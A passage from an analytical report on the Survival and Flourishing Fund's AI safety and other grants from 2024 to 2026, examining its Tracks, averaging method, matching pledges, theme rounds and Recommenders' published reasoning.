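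Many organisations had applied to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) round. To avoid paying twice for the same need, SFF waited for the Lightspeed amounts and entered them into the S-process, so that an applicant with Lightspeed money would start further along each Recommender's curve. FAR AI, a research group, received $472,577 from Lightspeed and $404,000 from SFF's round.

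The combined table is hard to read because Lightspeed paid in two stages and a Speculation Grant could replace the second payment. Orthogonal's entry, for example, shows $493,000 from Lightspeed and $0 from the S-process, with $438,000 and $275,000 in brackets. According to the footnotes, Orthogonal, another research group, was to receive the two bracketed amounts, a total of $713,000.

SFF published the amounts but didn't name Lightspeed's Recommenders or give their reasons. In 68 rows, the receiving charity and the purpose are both "TBD", to be filled in by a Lightspeed announcement. Project names such as "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" and "Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition" partly make up for this, because they describe the work more specifically than "general support" does.

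### The Initiative Committee

SFF created the Initiative Committee in 2024 to make grants that nobody had applied for. Tallinn discusses ideas with Critch and Eric Rogstad, both SFF advisors, and with two to five anonymous people who vote to approve or reject each one. The committee then approaches the people it wants to support, either to offer general funding or to propose a project of its own. It has an email address for suggestions, which SFF describes as unresponsive by default.

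The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists 28 grants for 2024, totaling $16.6 million. These grants account for nearly all of the $17 million gap between the year's total on SFF's homepage and the total for its announced rounds.

The average committee grant was about $590,000, more than twice the average in the main round. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. The Signal Foundation, which supports the messaging app, received $1 million.

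Some organisations received money from both the committee and the main round, so the main round's table can understate their support. The table lists $513,500 for Lightcone, but the committee gave Lightcone another $1.92 million, including $200,000 to develop hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips.

SFF publishes the year, amount, recipient and purpose of each committee grant. It doesn't publish the votes, the voters' names, the reasons, or which ideas the committee rejected. One entry is an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to Mowshowitz, who was also a Recommender in that year's main round. The list doesn't show whether he received it before or after the round, or what prompted it. Such gifts may be a sensible way to support independent writers, but readers who rely on his accounts of SFF should know about this one.

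The committee's list stops at 2024, with a warning that later grants might not be listed yet. The 2025 total on SFF's homepage, $35 million, matches the main round alone. Either the committee gave little or nothing that year, or SFF hasn't added its grants.

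## 2024 to 2026: grant tables that show which group recommended what

In 2024, SFF divided the twelve Recommenders in its main round into three Tracks and added a simulated thirteenth Recommender. It then published a table showing how much of each organisation's money was recommended by each Track and by the simulated Recommender. Earlier tables showed at most which donor paid. In the same year, an anonymous committee was also making grants for SFF without publishing its reasons.

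### The three Tracks

The Main Track had six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the Freedom Track is for finding ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track is for finding ways AI can "empower the disempowered". The Main Track covers both subjects and everything else the fund values, so it has the largest planned budget.

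Applicants can flag an application for one or both specialised Tracks. Flagging only draws attention to the application, because every Recommender may evaluate every eligible application. A Track is therefore a group of Recommenders with money to direct, and an organisation that never mentioned freedom can still get most of its money from the Freedom Track.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these amounts for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research group in San Francisco, in the 2024 table:

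| Source of the recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $1,508,000 |
| Freedom Track | $42,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $71,000 |
| Total | $1,621,000 |

The four amounts add up to the total, which was the largest recommendation of the round. The Main Track accounted for 93% of it. The organisation already had $1,120,000 from Speculation Grants, which left $501,000 to pay.

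The columns show only who paid, so the zero doesn't show whether the Fairness Recommenders approved of the organisation. They may have thought it worthless, or they may have liked it and seen that the Main Track was already paying for it.

The $1,508,000 is also a combined total for six people. One of them could have directed nearly all of it, or each could have directed an equal share.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

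The simulated Recommender makes up for a weakness of the turn-taking method. In the invented round described earlier, Cedar came last although both Recommenders liked it. A third Recommender using the average of their curves would have funded Cedar first.

Some organisations in the 2024 table were in a similar position to Cedar. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, received $97,000, the think tank Pour Demain $70,000, and Columbia University's History Lab $27,000. None of the three Tracks gave them anything, so all of the money came from the simulated Recommender.

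In 2024 it spread $1.69 million over 43 of the 80 rows, and its largest recommendation was $119,000. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million to only 31 of the 88 rows, and three organisations accounted for 42% of that: the research group FAR AI ($676,000), the Centre for the Governance of AI ($431,000) and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($402,000). Almost three quarters of FAR AI's recommendation came from the average, and the six Main Track Recommenders together contributed $63,000.

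Averaging gives the specialised Tracks half the weight, because they supply six of the twelve Recommenders, but in 2024 they directed only 32% of the money that went through real people. The average also isn't weighted by how much Tallinn trusts each Recommender. He presumably decides how much money to send through the simulated Recommender, though SFF doesn't explain how.

SFF also doesn't explain how it makes the curves comparable. In 2024 it described an "equal weighted average" of the Recommenders' curves, which, taken literally, would favour whoever used the largest numbers. In 2025 it said, more carefully, that the weights give each Recommender equal influence. That implies rescaling, which could be done in several ways. Dividing each person's curves by their highest value would produce different grants from dividing them by the total area under the curves.

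### Estimates and results

SFF publishes a planned budget for each Track before a round, so readers can compare the plan with the result. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 estimate | 2024 recommended | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
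| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |
| Whole round | 5–15 | 19.01 | 10–20 | 34.33 |

The totals in the bottom row leave out Speculation Grants that exceeded the later recommendation. With those grants included, the rounds total $19.86 million and $34.92 million.

In 2024 the amounts directed through each Track were fairly close to the plan. In 2025 the three Freedom Recommenders directed three and a half times the top of their range, while the three Fairness Recommenders directed less than the bottom of theirs. The average Freedom Recommender directed $1.1 million in 2024 and $4.7 million in 2025, while the Main Track average rose from $2.0 million to $2.5 million. The Freedom Track accounted for about 70% of the round's growth.

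SFF's only comment is that Recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinctions between Tracks less meaningful. It supports this with a second breakdown of the same $34.33 million, by how applicants had flagged their applications:

| Flag on the application | Recommended, $ million |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18.91 |
| Both fairness and freedom | 10.71 |
| Fairness only | 3.60 |
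| Freedom only | 1.11 |

Applications with a freedom flag received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money must have gone to applications without the flag, and probably much more. Applications flagged only for fairness received twice as much as the Fairness Recommenders had to give, so at least half of that money came from other sources. Many applicants flagged both subjects, which has no downside for them and gives the Recommenders little information.

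The main tables also show that some organisations got money from a specialised Track and nothing from the other two Tracks. If the Tracks really funded different kinds of work, most of a specialised Track's money would go to such organisations.

| Share of the Track's money going to organisations that no other Track supported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Track | 93% | 28% |
| Freedom Track | 55% | 14% |

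In 2024 the Fairness Track mostly supported university labs and public-interest groups that the other Recommenders left alone. By 2025 both specialised Tracks were giving most of their money to organisations that someone else was also funding. This measure exaggerates the change a little, because a token sum from a second Track is enough to count as support. The Centre for the Governance of AI had $318,000 from the Fairness Track and only $7,000 from the Freedom Track. But the Freedom Track's five largest recommendations in 2025 don't suggest much specialisation either:

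| Organisation | Freedom Track | Main Track |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,561,000 | $46,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $1,002,000 | $12,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $749,000 | $274,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $689,000 | $17,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $584,000 | $958,000 |

At least three of these are established groups in AI safety research, the sort of applicant for which SFF had designed the Main Track.

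Grants that crossed track boundaries explain where the Freedom Track's money went, but not why there was so much of it. Recommenders can't increase their own budgets, because the Funder controls them. So Tallinn most likely wanted the track's three Recommenders to direct more money, either because he trusted them or because he liked what they proposed to fund. The Fairness Track's shortfall could mean that he wanted its Recommenders to direct less. They may also have found too little they wanted to support, if they could still return money to the Funder as in 2021.

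The new Matching Pledges may have helped push the Freedom Track above its range. SFF gave a boost to applicants who agreed to raise outside money, and 56% of the Freedom Track's money went to organisations with such pledges, compared with 40% of the Main Track's. But even without those organisations, the Freedom Track directed $6.2 million, which is still above its range.

### How a Matching Pledge works

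A Matching Pledge is a promise to pay an organisation up to a fixed amount, in proportion to what other donors give it before a deadline. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 to spread funding across more donors, encourage donors who want to give more, and make organisations better at raising money and less dependent on SFF.

Each organisation chooses its own deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4. If P is the pledge, r the rate and D the outside donations that arrive in time, then

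payment = the smaller of P and r × D

and the organisation needs P ÷ r in outside donations to claim everything. SFF's example is a pledge of $100,000 at a rate of 2, which takes $50,000 of donations.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group known as GovAI, received a recommendation of $756,000 in 2025. It had already been awarded $60,000 of this as a Speculation Grant. The other $696,000 was a pledge at a rate of 0.25, with a deadline of September 30, 2026. To claim all of it, GovAI had to raise

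$696,000 ÷ 0.25 = $2,784,000

If the grantee raised $1 million, it would get $250,000 and lose the other $446,000. A reader who saw only "$756,000" would think the grant was much more certain than it was.

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference, as these five pledges show:

| Organisation | Pledge | Rate | Deadline | Donations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25 | September 30, 2026 | $2,876,000 |
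| GovAI | $696,000 | 0.25 | September 30, 2026 | $2,784,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,392,000 | 1 | December 31, 2025 | $1,392,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $306,000 | 1.5 | December 31, 2025 | $204,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3 | June 30, 2026 | $90,000 |

The 29 organisations together had to raise about $15.4 million to claim their $8.83 million in pledges. Four of them chose a rate of 0.25, and those four had to raise 59% of the outside money to claim 26% of the pledges. Another 22 chose a rate of 1, and none of the 29 chose 4.

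### Why an organisation would choose a low rate

A high rate looks better for the organisation because it has to raise less and can offer donors $3 for every dollar they give instead of 25 cents. A low rate is attractive because of the boost. SFF says its algorithm "incorporated the impact of the outside funding required to claim the Matching Pledge", and a low rate requires more outside funding.

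The announcement doesn't give a formula, but the earlier curves show how large the effect could be. The table compares a plain $50,000 grant with pledges of the same size for an applicant whose first dollar is worth 8 and whose curve falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. It assumes that the algorithm credits the pledge with all the donations it requires.

| | Outside donations | Money reaching the applicant | Value compared with a plain grant |
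|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grant | $0 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Pledge at rate 4 | $12,500 | $62,500 | 1.2 |
| Pledge at rate 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 1.9 |
| Pledge at rate 0.25 | $200,000 | $250,000 | 3.7 |

On this assumption, each of Tallinn's dollars would buy almost four times as much at the lowest rate. A boost close to that size would move many applicants up a Recommender's list. It might also explain why FAR AI and GovAI, both with a rate of 0.25, did so well with the Synthetic Mean Recommender. An applicant that most people moderately like could rank above their favourites once the algorithm multiplies its value. But SFF may have used a smaller boost, and both groups may simply have had wide support.

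The assumption also credits the pledge with some donations that would have arrived anyway. An organisation that raises $3 million every year can choose a rate of 0.25, collect its usual donations and claim the full amount without persuading anyone new. A small group with few donors can't do this safely and has to choose a higher rate, which brings a smaller boost. Unless the algorithm corrects for this, it gives an advantage to organisations that are already good at raising money. That would work against the aim of encouraging donors to give more, although Tallinn would still pay a smaller share of each budget.

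### Which pledges did organisations claim?

Every deadline for the 2025 pledges had passed by October 1, 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list of November 21 still showed the full pledged amounts, with a note that the fund would pay them if the organisations raised outside funds. The list has no column for money claimed or paid, and it doesn't show which organisations raised the funds. Recipients may have announced their own results.

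Nobody can calculate from SFF's lists how much of the 2025 round Tallinn paid. Besides the $8.83 million in pledges, another $0.88 million of Speculation Grants became conditional on outside donations, so $9.71 million, or 28% of what the round recommended, depended on other donors. The grant list shows some of the changes to Speculation Grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's entire $1,607,000 is now a pledge, and Lightcone's pledge is now $650,000 instead of $500,000.

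SFF kept the programme in 2026. The main round's rows contain 39 pledges worth $9.0 million, all from Tallinn. The largest is $1,426,000 for METR, which tests what AI models can do. The cumulative list omits the rates and deadlines, so readers can't repeat the GovAI calculation for the new pledges.

Tallinn has since used matching outside the grant rounds, for a prize that SFC offers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises. The prize is for starting security inspections in which frontier AI companies help to examine one another under independent supervision. Tallinn promises $5 million outright and another dollar for every two that other funders give, up to $5 million more. If other funders gave $10 million, the prize would reach its maximum of $20 million.

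### What the next $5 million would have bought

SFF also helps outside donors by publishing what the S-process would have recommended if Tallinn had given more. It did this for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. It can do this because the Recommenders' curves already cover larger budgets.

For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated two larger budgets, one with an extra $5 million and one with an extra $15 million. Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders covered the first $5 million but not the next $10 million, so SFF divided the $10 million among the Recommenders in proportion to those curves. SFF left out any recommendation that was both under $100,000 and less than 10% of what the organisation had asked for.

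The two columns of the published list are cumulative. The first totals about $4.85 million, and the second, which includes the first, totals about $14.2 million. A donor who added them together would count the first column's amounts twice.

| Receiving charity | From an extra $5 million | From an extra $15 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 | $170,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 | $990,000 |
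| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 | $750,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 | $420,000 |
| Whistleblower Netzwerk | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, would have been the largest recipient of the first $5 million, with 16% of the listed money. From the next $10 million it would have got less than 2%. METR's share would have risen from under 5% to more than 10%. (SecureBio also receives money for SecureDNA, a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its row may refer to either.)

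The simplest interpretation is that SecureBio's supporters thought it urgently needed the next few hundred thousand dollars but had little use for more. METR's supporters had other priorities for the first $5 million, but they thought METR could use over a million dollars once those were funded. A donor with $500,000 might therefore start with SecureBio, while one with $10 million could usefully give more to METR.

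The method changed between the two steps, which makes this less certain. If the people who favoured METR received a larger share of the last $10 million than of the first $5 million, METR would gain without anyone changing their opinion of it. SFF doesn't publish each Recommender's share, so readers can't separate the two effects.

Even so, this list includes applicants that narrowly missed funding, which the ordinary grant lists leave out. Manifold for Charity appears with $580,000 and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence with $360,000, both from the extra $5 million. Neither is a receiving charity in the list of what Tallinn funded. Together they would have received almost a fifth of the listed money.

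It's odd for an applicant to go from nothing to $580,000 when the budget grows by about 15%. A Recommender's curve for the applicant might have been nearly flat, so that once the applicant reached the top of the Recommender's list, it stayed there for hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the curve had been a steep straight line, the applicant would have gained a little at a time. Tallinn might also have removed a recommendation by hand, which then reappeared in the simulation. SFF doesn't discuss either possibility.

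SFF keeps the size of requests private, but readers can infer a little about it from the minimum threshold. A $10,000 recommendation from the extra $15 million, such as the one paid through the charity Convergence Analysis, can appear only if the applicant asked for about $100,000 or less.

SFF asks donors to write in if they make a significant contribution after reading the list. It doesn't say there how much money the 2024 list attracted.

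### A second Funder in 2026

For 2026 SFF kept the three Tracks and added three Theme Rounds. It expected to distribute $20–40 million across all of them.

| | Recommenders | Estimate, $ million | Application deadline | Results expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | April 22 | September |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | April 22 | September |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | April 22 | September |
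| Climate change | Separate panel | 2–4 | June 10 | End of November |
| Animal welfare | Separate panel | 2–4 | June 24 | End of November |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | Separate panel | 2–4 | July 8 | End of November |

The first three rows make up the main round, with a combined estimate of $14–28 million. The result was $63.64 million, more than twice the top of that range and 82% more than in 2025. It looks as if Tallinn had greatly increased his giving, but the rows of the grant list suggest otherwise:

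| | Tallinn, $ million | Moskovitz, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations | 25.1 | 29.0 |
| Matching Pledges | 9.0 | 0 |
| Total | 34.1 | 29.0 |

These add up to $63.1 million, about $0.5 million less than SFF announced. Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts might account for the difference, as in earlier rounds. Tallinn's share is almost the same as the $34.33 million of 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. SFF had named only Tallinn as Funder when it invited applications, which helps explain why the estimate was so low, though Tallinn's share alone exceeded it by about $6 million.

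The two donors' amounts differ widely. Moskovitz gave Lightcone $3,011,000, while Tallinn gave it $178,000 and pledged $493,000. Tallinn gave Oath Technologies $2,732,000, and Moskovitz gave it $243,000. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which studies ageing, got $1,168,000 from Moskovitz and $1,000 from Tallinn, who also pledged $189,000. Of the 115 rows, 45 list Tallinn alone and none list Moskovitz alone, though some of Tallinn's contributions are tiny. The donors may have trusted different Recommenders or adjusted their results differently.

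SFF published a separate announcement for the main round, as it had in earlier years, and added the grants to its cumulative list, which now divides the money between the two donors and marks the pledges. The list has no columns for the Tracks, but it has none for 2024 or 2025 either, so their absence doesn't indicate that SFF has stopped publishing the split by Track.

### The Theme Rounds

The Theme Rounds separate subjects much more strictly than the Tracks do. Each round has its own panel, chosen for expertise in the subject, and only that panel reviews its applications. An application can enter only one Theme Round. A Freedom Recommender could spend millions on general AI safety research in 2025, but a climate Recommender will see only the applications in the climate round. The panels therefore can't all favour the same popular organisations unless those organisations submit a separate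 project for each theme.

SFF describes all three subjects broadly. The climate round covers energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystems and policy. SFF chose emissions as a focus partly because they are easy to measure. It calls AI's present effect on the environment "tiny on a global scale", but thinks much larger effects are plausible in the coming decades. The animal round ranges from legislation and alternative proteins to communication between species. The third round is for technical research on enhancing human bodies and minds, and for philosophical work on how people should use such enhancements.

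The subjects can still overlap between rounds. The Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication, received $111,000 from the two donors in the main round, although its work would also have suited the animal round.

SFF had tried a round on one subject before. In 2024 it held one for "flexHEGs", flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $1–4 million and announced $4.1 million. The nine rows in the cumulative list show three donors:

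| Donor | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,699,000 | Companies |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | Universities and non-profits |
| Blake Borgeson | $400,000 | All of them |

The last two totals are exact, which suggests fixed budgets, like McCaleb's in 2020. Tallinn and the institute never funded the same row. They seem to have divided the recipients by legal form, perhaps because giving charitable money to companies is more complicated. Only $2.7 million of this round was Tallinn's, so his giving outside SFF in 2024 was probably about $1.4 million more than the $10 million estimated earlier.

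SFF expected to announce the results of all three Theme Rounds by the end of November 2026. Its grant list of November 21 contained none of them, and SFF had announced only the main round on its homepage as of November 16.

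## 2024 to 2026: Recommenders explain their choices in public

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables for 2024 and 2025 show which Track recommended a grant, but not which person did or why. SFF lets Recommenders supply this information themselves by publishing their own first and final curves, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and colleagues' anonymity.

In a small Track, one person's published numbers can reveal a lot about someone else's. Suppose a Track of three gave an organisation $300,000, and two members published figures showing that they had directed $40,000 and $60,000 of it. The third must have directed the other $200,000. After a few such subtractions, a reader who knows the field might guess who that person is. SFF accepts this risk but considers deliberate attempts to unmask evaluators disrespectful to them, since they gave their time on the condition of anonymity.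 Six of the twelve Recommenders stayed anonymous in 2024, and three in 2025.

Two Recommenders have written at length about these rounds: Mowshowitz, who served in both, and Benjamin Todd, who served in 2024. They gave their reasons in prose, mainly to help other donors, but neither published his curves.

### Mowshowitz's second round

In 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz had more money than good places to send it. In 2024, he found more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. He partly credited the requirement of a Speculation Grant of at least $10,000, which he thought removed many weak applications. Of the 71 Speculation Grants in the 2024 table, 21 are for exactly $10,000.

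He had well over 100 applications to evaluate, and roughly $1 million depended on his decisions, but he had no more time than in 2021. The Recommenders met three or four times, for three hours each time. For most applications, he read the text once, looked at some of the links, decided the organisation was unlikely to reach his bar, and entered a curve. For a few, he emailed people who knew the work or interviewed the applicant, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. He also got a little help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

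He still had to enter a curve for applicants he would never fund, because the Synthetic Mean Recommender uses everyone's curves. Some of the money it directed therefore depended on impressions from a single reading. Averaging twelve people's curves cancels out some individual mistakes, but not a bias that all hurried readers share.

Mowshowitz described one such bias in himself. He felt most confident when he had a single hard-to-fake signal, such as a trusted friend vouching for a project or an accomplishment he could check. He admitted that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it, doubted that he had done enough, and apologised to outsiders whose projects he might have funded if he'd had more time.

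The Tracks made the shortage of time worse, because he could compare notes only with the two other members of the Freedom Track. He also found it hard to say what promoted freedom. Light regulation now might prevent harsher rules later, for instance, and nobody is free if AI kills everyone. When he asked how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He ranked the few applications that made a strong case about freedom substantially higher, and otherwise supported whatever seemed best. This helps explain why the Freedom Track gave so much to general AI safety work.

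Many applicants now asked for far more than they had ever spent, as Mowshowitz's 2021 post had implied they should. He went through the applications again to correct for this, favouring modest requests.

A software change helped Mowshowitz by letting Recommenders build a curve from several straight segments. For example, an applicant might ask for $500,000 when a Recommender thinks only the first $100,000 is important and the best alternative use of the money is worth 4 per dollar. With a single straight line from 10 down to zero at $500,000, the applicant would get $300,000. With segments, the Recommender can keep the value near 10 up to $100,000 and then drop it to zero, so the applicant gets $100,000. Mowshowitz guessed that applicants still benefited on average from asking for more, though less than before.

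He also took other donors into account. He gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected other people to favour them. He avoided large grants to METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although he admired both. METR could raise money from donors outside the field, and MIRI needed more than his whole budget. He still thought a small contribution was useful as a sign of endorsement. The 2024 table is consistent with this, listing $2,000 from the Freedom Track for METR and $54,000 for MIRI.

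This resembles the invented round in which Rana leaves Cedar for Tom to fund, except that Mowshowitz said openly what he was doing. His guess about training programmes was right that year. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, got $639,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Freedom Track. If the Main Track's recommenders had made the same guess about the Freedom Track, MATS could have received nothing.

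### *The Big Nonprofits Post*

After the round, Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, recommended organisations to other donors. The post has 74 entries, including one for his own think tank, Balsa Research, and one for his blog. Most of the others had applied to SFF. Each entry names a leader, describes the work and gives two ratings:

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
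| Money the organisation could still use | Under about $250,000 | About $250,000 to $2 million | Over about $2 million |
| Entries at each level of confidence | 21 | 20 | 33 |

An organization listed with low confidence is still recommended, since the post leaves out most of SFF's applicants. Low confidence often means only that the recommender had no time to check.

His entry for the AI Futures Project comes close to a grant rationale. He called it the most "shut up and take my money" application of all. He thought well of its forecasting work and wanted to reward its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his apparent wealth to keep his right to speak about OpenAI when he left the company. The Freedom Track recommended $352,000 for the project, 70% of its total that year.

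The post contains far fewer reasons for refusing money. Mowshowitz left out organisations if he had nothing helpful to say about them or if they didn't want to appear. Several asked him to remove entries he had already written. SFF recommended $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute in 2024, none of it from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz had called the institute harmful in 2021, but it is missing from the post, so readers can't tell whether he still objected to it.

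He also kept some of his evidence private, so readers cannot check it. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises on how institutions govern AI, gave him confidential information. He wrote that the information confirmed several big successes, including better safety practices at a major AI company.

A year later, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) combined what Mowshowitz had learned in his last two rounds, added some organisations that hadn't applied to either, and set a higher bar for new entries. He was less sceptical of training programmes this time, partly because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have much more money to donate.

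Mowshowitz also said that Tallinn created SFF largely to avoid making donation decisions himself. Tallinn could then truthfully tell people that the decisions weren't his, and worry less that everyone he talked to was trying to raise money. If so, he has a reason to avoid explaining individual grants, because each explanation would invite people to lobby him. But he still partly controls the decisions.

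Mowshowitz didn't produce a 2026 edition. On December 1, he said in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hadn't had time, and he offered a shorter update on his top picks. The update concentrates on Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, which has published a report on its first round of grants.

### Three organisations in the posts and in the tables

The table below lists Mowshowitz's confidence ratings and SFF's recommendations for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), Palisade Research and Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). ACS studies how AI systems interact, Palisade demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, and PIBBSS runs fellowships for new researchers. The totals include money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

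| Organisation and year | His confidence | Freedom Track | Main Track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, 2024 | Medium | $12,000 | $0 | $64,000 |
| ACS, 2025 | High | $689,000 | $17,000 | $706,000 |
| Palisade, 2024 | High | $0 | $586,000 | $586,000 |
| Palisade, 2025 | High | $441,000 | $477,000 | $1,133,000 |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Low | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| PIBBSS, 2025 | Low | $1,002,000 | $12,000 | $1,014,000 |

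His stated views match the funding most closely for ACS. He raised his rating after the group's work on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control to AI little by little, without a sudden takeover. He also wrote that he had ranked ACS very highly in the 2025 round, and the Freedom Track supplied almost all of its money. He probably directed some of the $689,000, but we can't tell how much from the table, because the track's budget that year was large enough for any one of its three Recommenders to have funded the whole grant.

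Mowshowitz rated Palisade highly in 2024, but the Freedom Track gave it nothing. Unless Tallinn removed money afterwards, Mowshowitz directed none there. He had warned that his money would run out before he got through even the applications he was keenest on. The Main Track's $586,000 for Palisade would also have made his next dollar to it less valuable. By late 2025, he had watched several of Palisade's demonstrations and thought they had mattered. The Freedom Track gave it $441,000 that year, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a change of mind, because the Track also had over four times as much money as in 2024.

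PIBBSS is the reverse case. Mowshowitz had low confidence in it both years. In 2025 he thought it a better bet than many similar programmes, but wanted to see bigger successes. Yet the Freedom Track recommended just over $1 million, nearly all of it as a Matching Pledge. The boost for matching may have moved PIBBSS up his list despite his doubts, but more likely one or both of his colleagues were much keener than he was. SFF discourages the kind of guessing it would take to work out which.

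His ratings also differ from his curves because he wrote them for outside donors, who would give after SFF's money had arrived. For example, he recommended several groups that pass donations on to others, although he had decided early in the 2024 round not to fund any of them himself. In 2025 he kept his high rating for the AI Futures Project but noted that it needed no more money for now. SFF had just recommended $2,035,000 for it, three quarters of that from the Main Track.

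A Recommender's final curves may not express what he wanted. Mowshowitz wrote that in 2025 he gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he later wished, because of quirks in how matching worked and his attempts to adjust for them. The project received $378,000, of which $356,000 came from the Freedom Track. Almost all of the total was a pledge at a rate of 0.25, so the project had to raise $1,432,000 to claim the full amount. Mowshowitz may have lowered his curve too far when trying to offset the boost from matching, but a reader who saw only the table would take the smaller sum for a considered judgement.

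### Organisations that a Recommender could not fund

Lightcone Infrastructure was Mowshowitz's top recommendation across all categories in 2025. The Freedom Track gave it $26,000 of its $1,311,000. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to host Lightcone, and declared a conflict of interest. If the rule he described in 2021 still applied, he couldn't direct money to Lightcone, so his enthusiasm doesn't explain the grant.

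SFF also recommended $33,000 for Balsa in 2024, all of it from the Freedom Track. One of that Track's three members ran Balsa. Under the same rule, the other two must have made the decision, but the table doesn't record who stood aside.

In 2025, two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. MIRI's row shows $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Their having to stand aside probably explains only part of this gap, because the Main Track had given MIRI nothing in 2024, when neither man was a named Recommender. Mowshowitz held back in 2024 mainly because MIRI needed more than his whole budget, a reason that would also have carried less weight once the Freedom Track had more money.

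### Benjamin Todd's account

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was a Main Track Recommender in 2024. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, Todd (2025) described gaps he had noticed during the round.

Good Ventures, a foundation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, provided more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety. According to Todd, it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital minds, and LessWrong and related organisations. It also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to seem influenced by an American donor.

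Todd guessed that many organisations in these groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that the funding bar they faced in SFF's round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as usual. If an ordinary project had to produce 10 units of value per dollar to get funded, theirs had to produce 15 to 30. He didn't show how he reached this estimate. Still, he gave a reason that applied to the round as a whole, which no row for a single grant could show. Many applicants had come to SFF because the largest donor wouldn't support them.

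Todd listed Lightcone among the organisations that had lost this support. But Moskovitz was Lightcone's largest donor in SFF's 2026 round, and the grant list includes no explanation for the change.

Todd was most specific about SecureBio. SFF recommended $254,000 for it in 2024, and he would have been happy with $1 million. The difference was over a third of an average Main Track Recommender's budget. In 2025, SFF recommended $754,000 for SecureBio, all from the Main Track.

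Todd cautioned donors that SFF's 2024 list of what a larger budget would have funded wasn't very reliable, because less thought had gone into what to do with additional money. Recommenders have little reason to perfect the part of a curve they don't expect to use. The same problem may affect SFF's 2025 list.

Todd and Mowshowitz evaluated the same applicants in 2024 but reached different conclusions about several of them:

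| Organisation | Todd | Mowshowitz | Main Track | Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Could use more money to host more fellows | Very good, but training is a low priority | $639,000 | $0 |
| Tarbell Fellowship (AI journalism) | Could use more money to host more fellows | Unsure that more investment is necessary | $507,000 | $3,000 |
| METR | Perhaps the leading evaluator, with fast-growing computing costs | Excellent, but able to raise money elsewhere | $166,000 | $2,000 |
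| SecureBio | One of the best groups in its field | Would fund SecureDNA first | $134,000 | $99,000 |

The first three rows fit the idea that each man's opinion influenced his own Track, but the last doesn't. The Freedom Track gave SecureBio $99,000 and SecureDNA only $3,000, the opposite of Mowshowitz's order. He had written that he hadn't investigated SecureDNA because he had other priorities, so his colleagues probably made that choice. Todd's influence is even harder to isolate, because he was one of six in his Track.

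### Recommenders with no known account

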